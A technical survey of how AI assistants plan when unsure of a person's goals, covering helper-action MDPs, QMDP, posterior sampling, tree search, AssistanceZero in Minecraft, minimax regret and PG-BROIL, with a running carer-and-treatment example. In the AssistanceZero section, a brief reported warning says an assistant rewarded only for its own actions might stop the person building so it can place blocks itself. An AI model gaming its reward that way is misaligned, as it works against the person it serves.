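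Their proof turns a logical puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The formula consists of several clauses, one of which is the person's hidden goal, and the assistant earns 1 if that clause comes out true. The person sets her variables at random. The assistant can be sure of earning 1 only if it can make every clause true whatever she does, and deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete. The averaging shortcut fails here because the effect of each move on the state depends on which clause is her goal. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, since the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late.

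A much better result holds for a restricted class called helper-action MDPs. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers help with one action, such as opening a particular door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder on her computer. If she thinks the action is good, she takes it and gains a bonus of 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer and loses nothing. An optimal policy can still be PSPACE-hard to find, but a simple rule comes close to optimal. The assistant considers the goals that her behaviour hasn't ruled out and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities.

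An assistant that knew her goal would never have an offer rejected, so the regret of this rule is the number of rejections. Each rejection leaves the surviving goals with at most half of their previous total probability. After n rejections, at most 2^(−n) is left, and this always includes the true goal g. So b(g) ≤ 2^(−n), which means that n ≤ −log₂ b(g). Averaging over the possible goals gives

expected regret ≤ −Σ_g b(g) log₂ b(g)

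The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant can expect at most three rejections, however long the task. Fern and colleagues construct a problem in which every policy's expected number of rejections is at least half the bound. An assistant that doesn't know how common each goal is can treat them all as equally likely and will still never get more than log₂ n rejections, where n is the number of goals.

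The choice between treatments falls outside this class, because giving the wrong one uses up the carer's only chance to help.

### Shortcuts

The simplest approximation is the mean MDP, in which the carer plans as if the belief will never change and so gives treatment x without asking anyone. But if a relative volunteers an answer first, the carer uses it and earns 8 on average instead of 6.

A second approximation, QMDP, comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It first solves the problem separately for each hypothesis and then averages the values:

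Q(s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a)

Q_θ(s, a) assumes that the agent acts optimally for θ after its first action, so the formula treats all uncertainty as if it vanishes after one step.

In the treatment example, x is worth 6 and y is worth 4, as before. Asking appears to be worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 under either hypothesis, because the carer expects to know the truth afterwards. So the carer asks, but the reasoning is bad because it ignores the relative's 80% reliability. Questioning a stranger would also appear to be worth 8.5. If the relative says "B", y is worth 7.27 and another question still appears to be worth 8.5, so the carer asks again, although the exact solution is to stop. With a supply of independent relatives, this carer keeps asking while the belief is between 0.15 and 0.85, and earns 6.19 on average.

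Now suppose the carer can also wait a day, which subtracts 0.1 from the reward. QMDP estimates the value of waiting at 9.9, so the carer waits. The carer learns nothing by waiting, so the estimate is the same the next day, and the patient never gets treated. A QMDP planner never gives up reward to choose an informative action over an uninformative one with the same physical effect. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as merely incidental.

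A third shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its belief, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then updates its belief and draws again. Ma and Lee note that sampling methods have strong theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning, where an agent can act many times and see the rewards. The carer, however, treats only one patient, and only once. Sampling leads to x with probability 0.6 and y with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. It never leads to a question, because an agent that acts as if it were certain has no reason to ask one. It would also never lead to a compromise treatment that isn't the best under any single hypothesis.

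| Method | What the carer does | Reward the method predicts | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Asks one relative, then treats | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mean MDP | Gives x | 6 | 6 |
| QMDP | Asks until the belief leaves the range 0.15 to 0.85 | 8.5 | 6.19 |
| QMDP, if waiting is possible | Waits for ever | 9.9 | Falls by 0.1 a day |
| Posterior sampling | Gives x or y at random | 10 | 5.2 |

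These failures matter less when the agent gets evidence without having to seek it. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) observes that planners of this kind work well when the actions that inform the agent are also rewarding in themselves. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses QMDP for a robot that has to infer which object a person is steering it towards. She keeps steering, so her intentions become clearer whatever the robot does. In a user study, people finished faster and with less input than with a standard method that predicts the goal and then blends the robot's movements with the person's, but their ratings were mixed because some minded losing control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a version that calculates each Q_θ as if the person will stop steering and the robot will finish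 alone. This needs no assumption about how she will steer in future, so errors in a model of her behaviour do less harm to the plan.

Tree search methods such as POMCP, published by David Silver and Joel Veness in 2010, can value information properly. The program draws a hypothesis from the belief, say A, and simulates asking the relative. It draws an answer from the observation model, simulates a treatment and records the reward under A. It repeats this thousands of times, concentrating on the steps that have gone well so far. About 86% of the runs in which the relative says "A" will have started from hypothesis A, so x will average about 8.57 in those runs. With enough runs, the program's estimate of the value of asking approaches 6.5.

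But the tree branches at every action and every answer, so a long plan may need far more runs than a computer can manage. In Fern and colleagues' experiments, looking further ahead improved the results only slightly and took much more computing. Their assistants could not ask questions, though, and looking ahead should help most when an assistant can ask them.

### A house with 10^400 possible designs

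*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies tree search to an assistance game in Minecraft. A person wants to build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see and has to infer from what she does. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten types of block (counting air), which allows more than 10^400 possible houses. Earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20 goals.

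No program can store a probability for each of 10^400 houses. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict, from the history of the game, how likely each type of block is at each position. This reduces the belief to 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of the next action, because each block counts separately towards the reward, but they leave out how blocks relate to each other, such as whether a red roof usually goes with white walls.

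The network's three other outputs predict the person's next action, suggest actions for the assistant, and estimate the total future reward. The search uses the predicted blocks to work out rewards and the predicted human actions to work out what will happen next. After each batch of simulated games, the program trains the network to match the actions the search favored, the rewards that followed, the simulated person's actions, and the house she was building. It then plays more games with the improved network.

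The collection of houses used for training serves as the prior, and the simulated person serves as the observation model. Nobody has to write down the probability of each human action under each possible house, as they would to apply Bayes' rule.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this method with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without searching ahead. They tested both with a simulated person on houses that neither had met in training:

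| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO mostly learned to do nothing. An assistant that hasn't yet inferred the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so the clearest signal early in training is that building loses points. The best version of PPO counted only the assistant's own actions towards its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

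After training, AssistanceZero did equally well when its network chose actions without search. The search therefore seems to matter mainly for training the network.

They also tested eight models of the person against recordings of five people building houses. One model, which approximated the Boltzmann formula, predicted real actions badly, with a cross entropy of 12.23 (lower is better) on games that people played alone. A model trained only to imitate the recordings scored 1.89, but it built more slowly than real people. The model they finally used, which combines imitation with search, scored 1.98 and built at nearly the human rate. These results are a reason for the carer not to use the Boltzmann formula as the observation model merely because it is convenient.

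With this better model of the person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut her actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained only to predict people's actions, much as code-completion programs are, built 2.3%. Further training on the actions of an expert human assistant raised this to 2.9%.

Real people also built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

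This is good evidence that a program can plan usefully with a vast number of reward hypotheses. But the conditions were favourable, because the builder knew exactly what she wanted, her goal didn't change, and a computer could score every block. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained on people's ratings of its behaviour, because it is hard to judge a step, such as moving left, on its own.

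### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its policy is close to optimal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves such guarantees for a simpler, one-step game that the two players repeat T times. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. There are finitely many preferences and actions, and no physical state carries over between rounds.

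Both players have to learn a shared code, in which each human action calls for a particular response. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^10 ways to match human actions to preferences and 10^10 ways to match responses to human actions, which makes 10^20 combinations. However, once the assistant has fixed its responses, the human can choose whichever action gets her the best result, so adding another useful response helps less when the code already contains many. Efficient algorithms exist for approximately maximising quantities with such diminishing returns.

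Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare what the players earn with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

α × (best total in hindsight) − (total earned)

They give efficient algorithms for which this shortfall, with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.632), grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so if the best pair would average 0.9 a round, the players are guaranteed an average approaching at least 0.57. If the players agree in advance on a map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as √T. Halving the shortfall per round then takes about four times as many rounds, compared with about 16 times as many without the agreement.

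No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 0.632 unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Few computer scientists expect this. The limit applies even though the two players want the same thing.

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the human follows her part of the algorithm, which repeatedly computes a joint plan from her past preferences and changes it only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, whereas the carer never finds out what a treatment was worth. The preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence has to be fixed before play begins, which excludes a recommender that changes its users' tastes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences may depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant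 can learn.

### Minimising the largest regret

A modeller can also drop the belief altogether and work with a set of reward functions that might be correct. The regret of a policy under a reward function is how much less it earns than the best policy for that function. Regan and Boutilier choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With treatment z, which is worth 7 under either hypothesis, the carer's figures are:

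| Treatment | Worth under A | Worth under B | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| y | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| z | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The carer chooses z, and can be sure of losing at most 3 by doing so if one of the two hypotheses is true.

An older rule, maximin, chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. It also selects z here, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose the only choices are physiotherapy, worth 10 under A and 0 under B, and rest, worth 1 under both. Maximin selects rest, whereas minimax regret selects physiotherapy, which is at most 1 worse than rest and may be 9 better.

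The method doesn't need a prior and can't use one, so a carer who was 99% sure of A would still choose z, giving up almost 3 on average. It also doesn't avoid the problem of comparing scales. Multiplying B's rewards by ten makes the largest regrets 100 for x, 10 for y and 30 for z, so the carer switches to y.

Minimax regret also has no simple Bellman equation. Suppose the carer gives x on Monday and y on Tuesday, and the rewards add up. Whichever hypothesis is true, the plan earns 10 and the best plan earns 20, so the regret is 10. A step-by-step calculation would take the worst case for each day separately, B on Monday and A on Tuesday, and give a regret of 20, although the patient has the same priorities on both days. Regan and Boutilier therefore solve a series of larger optimisation problems that keep the reward function the same over time. The exact version is practical only for small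 MDPs, but an approximation gave errors well under 10% on average.

To reduce the regret, their program asks questions of the form "is this action in this state worth at least b?" Suppose the carer knows only that x is worth between 4 and 10 to the patient, and y between 3 and 6. Choosing x could lose up to 6 − 4 = 2, while choosing y could lose up to 10 − 3 = 7. The carer asks whether x is worth at least 7. If so, x is certainly the better treatment, and the carer can stop without knowing either treatment's exact worth.

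Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing questions. One asks about the reward with the widest range of possible values. The other gives more weight to states and actions that occur often, either under the current policy or under the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, the weighted method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When it finished, 68% of the original uncertainty about rewards remained. The widest-range method left only 16% but reduced regret more slowly, because much of the information it gathered did not affect the choice of policy.

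In a second test, the program had to divide computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. The regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. When the program chose questions with maximin instead, its questions covered 68%. In all these tests, the answers came from a simulated user who made no mistakes. With real people, one wrong answer could permanently exclude the true reward function from the set.

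The program picks each question by a rule of thumb and doesn't calculate how likely each answer is. The modeller therefore doesn't have to specify a meta-level transition, but the program can't weigh the burden of a question against its expected benefit. The carer would have to decide separately when the patient had answered enough questions.

### Guarding against the worst part of a belief

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* keeps the belief but gives extra weight to the hypotheses under which a policy does badly. Its method, PG-BROIL, maximises

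λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst cases)

The second average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), taken over the worst 1 − α share of the belief. The designer chooses α, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. At λ = 1, the method plans with the average reward function.

Suppose the carer can give x or a milder treatment worth 5 under both hypotheses, and averages over the worst 40% of the belief. Treatment x is worth 6 on average and 0 in the worst 40%, so it scores 6λ, while the milder treatment scores 5. The carer gives x only if λ is above about 0.83.

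In one of the paper's tests, a robot can take a short cut through a grey area. The designers give it these beliefs about the reward for entering:

| Reward for entering | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Entering is worth 5 on average, but its average value over the worst tenth of the belief is −270. The robot drove straight through the area when λ was high and avoided it almost entirely when λ was low.

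In another test, a robot had to learn from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations that it should pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average. A method that planned with the mean reward function collected 1.6, and the best of four other methods collected 3.4. The demonstrations left unclear whether the robot should collect rubbish or just stay in the white area, and the mean reward function gave similar weight to both. PG-BROIL collected more because it had to do well under many hypotheses, including some that penalised sitting in the white area.

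The comparison somewhat overstates PG-BROIL's performance, because the paper reports results for the best value of λ, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. Very low values can also backfire. In the short-cut test, λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 on both the average and the worst cases, probably because training became unstable.

PG-BROIL can make a robot avoid the grey area, but it can't send the robot to ask someone whether the area is safe, because it holds the belief about the reward function fixed while it plans.

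A carer using minimax regret or CVaR could still choose to ask a question if the modeller added "ask the relative and follow the answer" to the list of policies. This policy is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1.5 = 6.5 whichever hypothesis is true, so its average over the worst cases is also 6.5. Its largest regret is 3.5, compared with 10 for x or y. If the only other choices were x and y, the carer would ask under either criterion. But to calculate the 6.5, the carer again needs to know that the relative is right 80% of the time.
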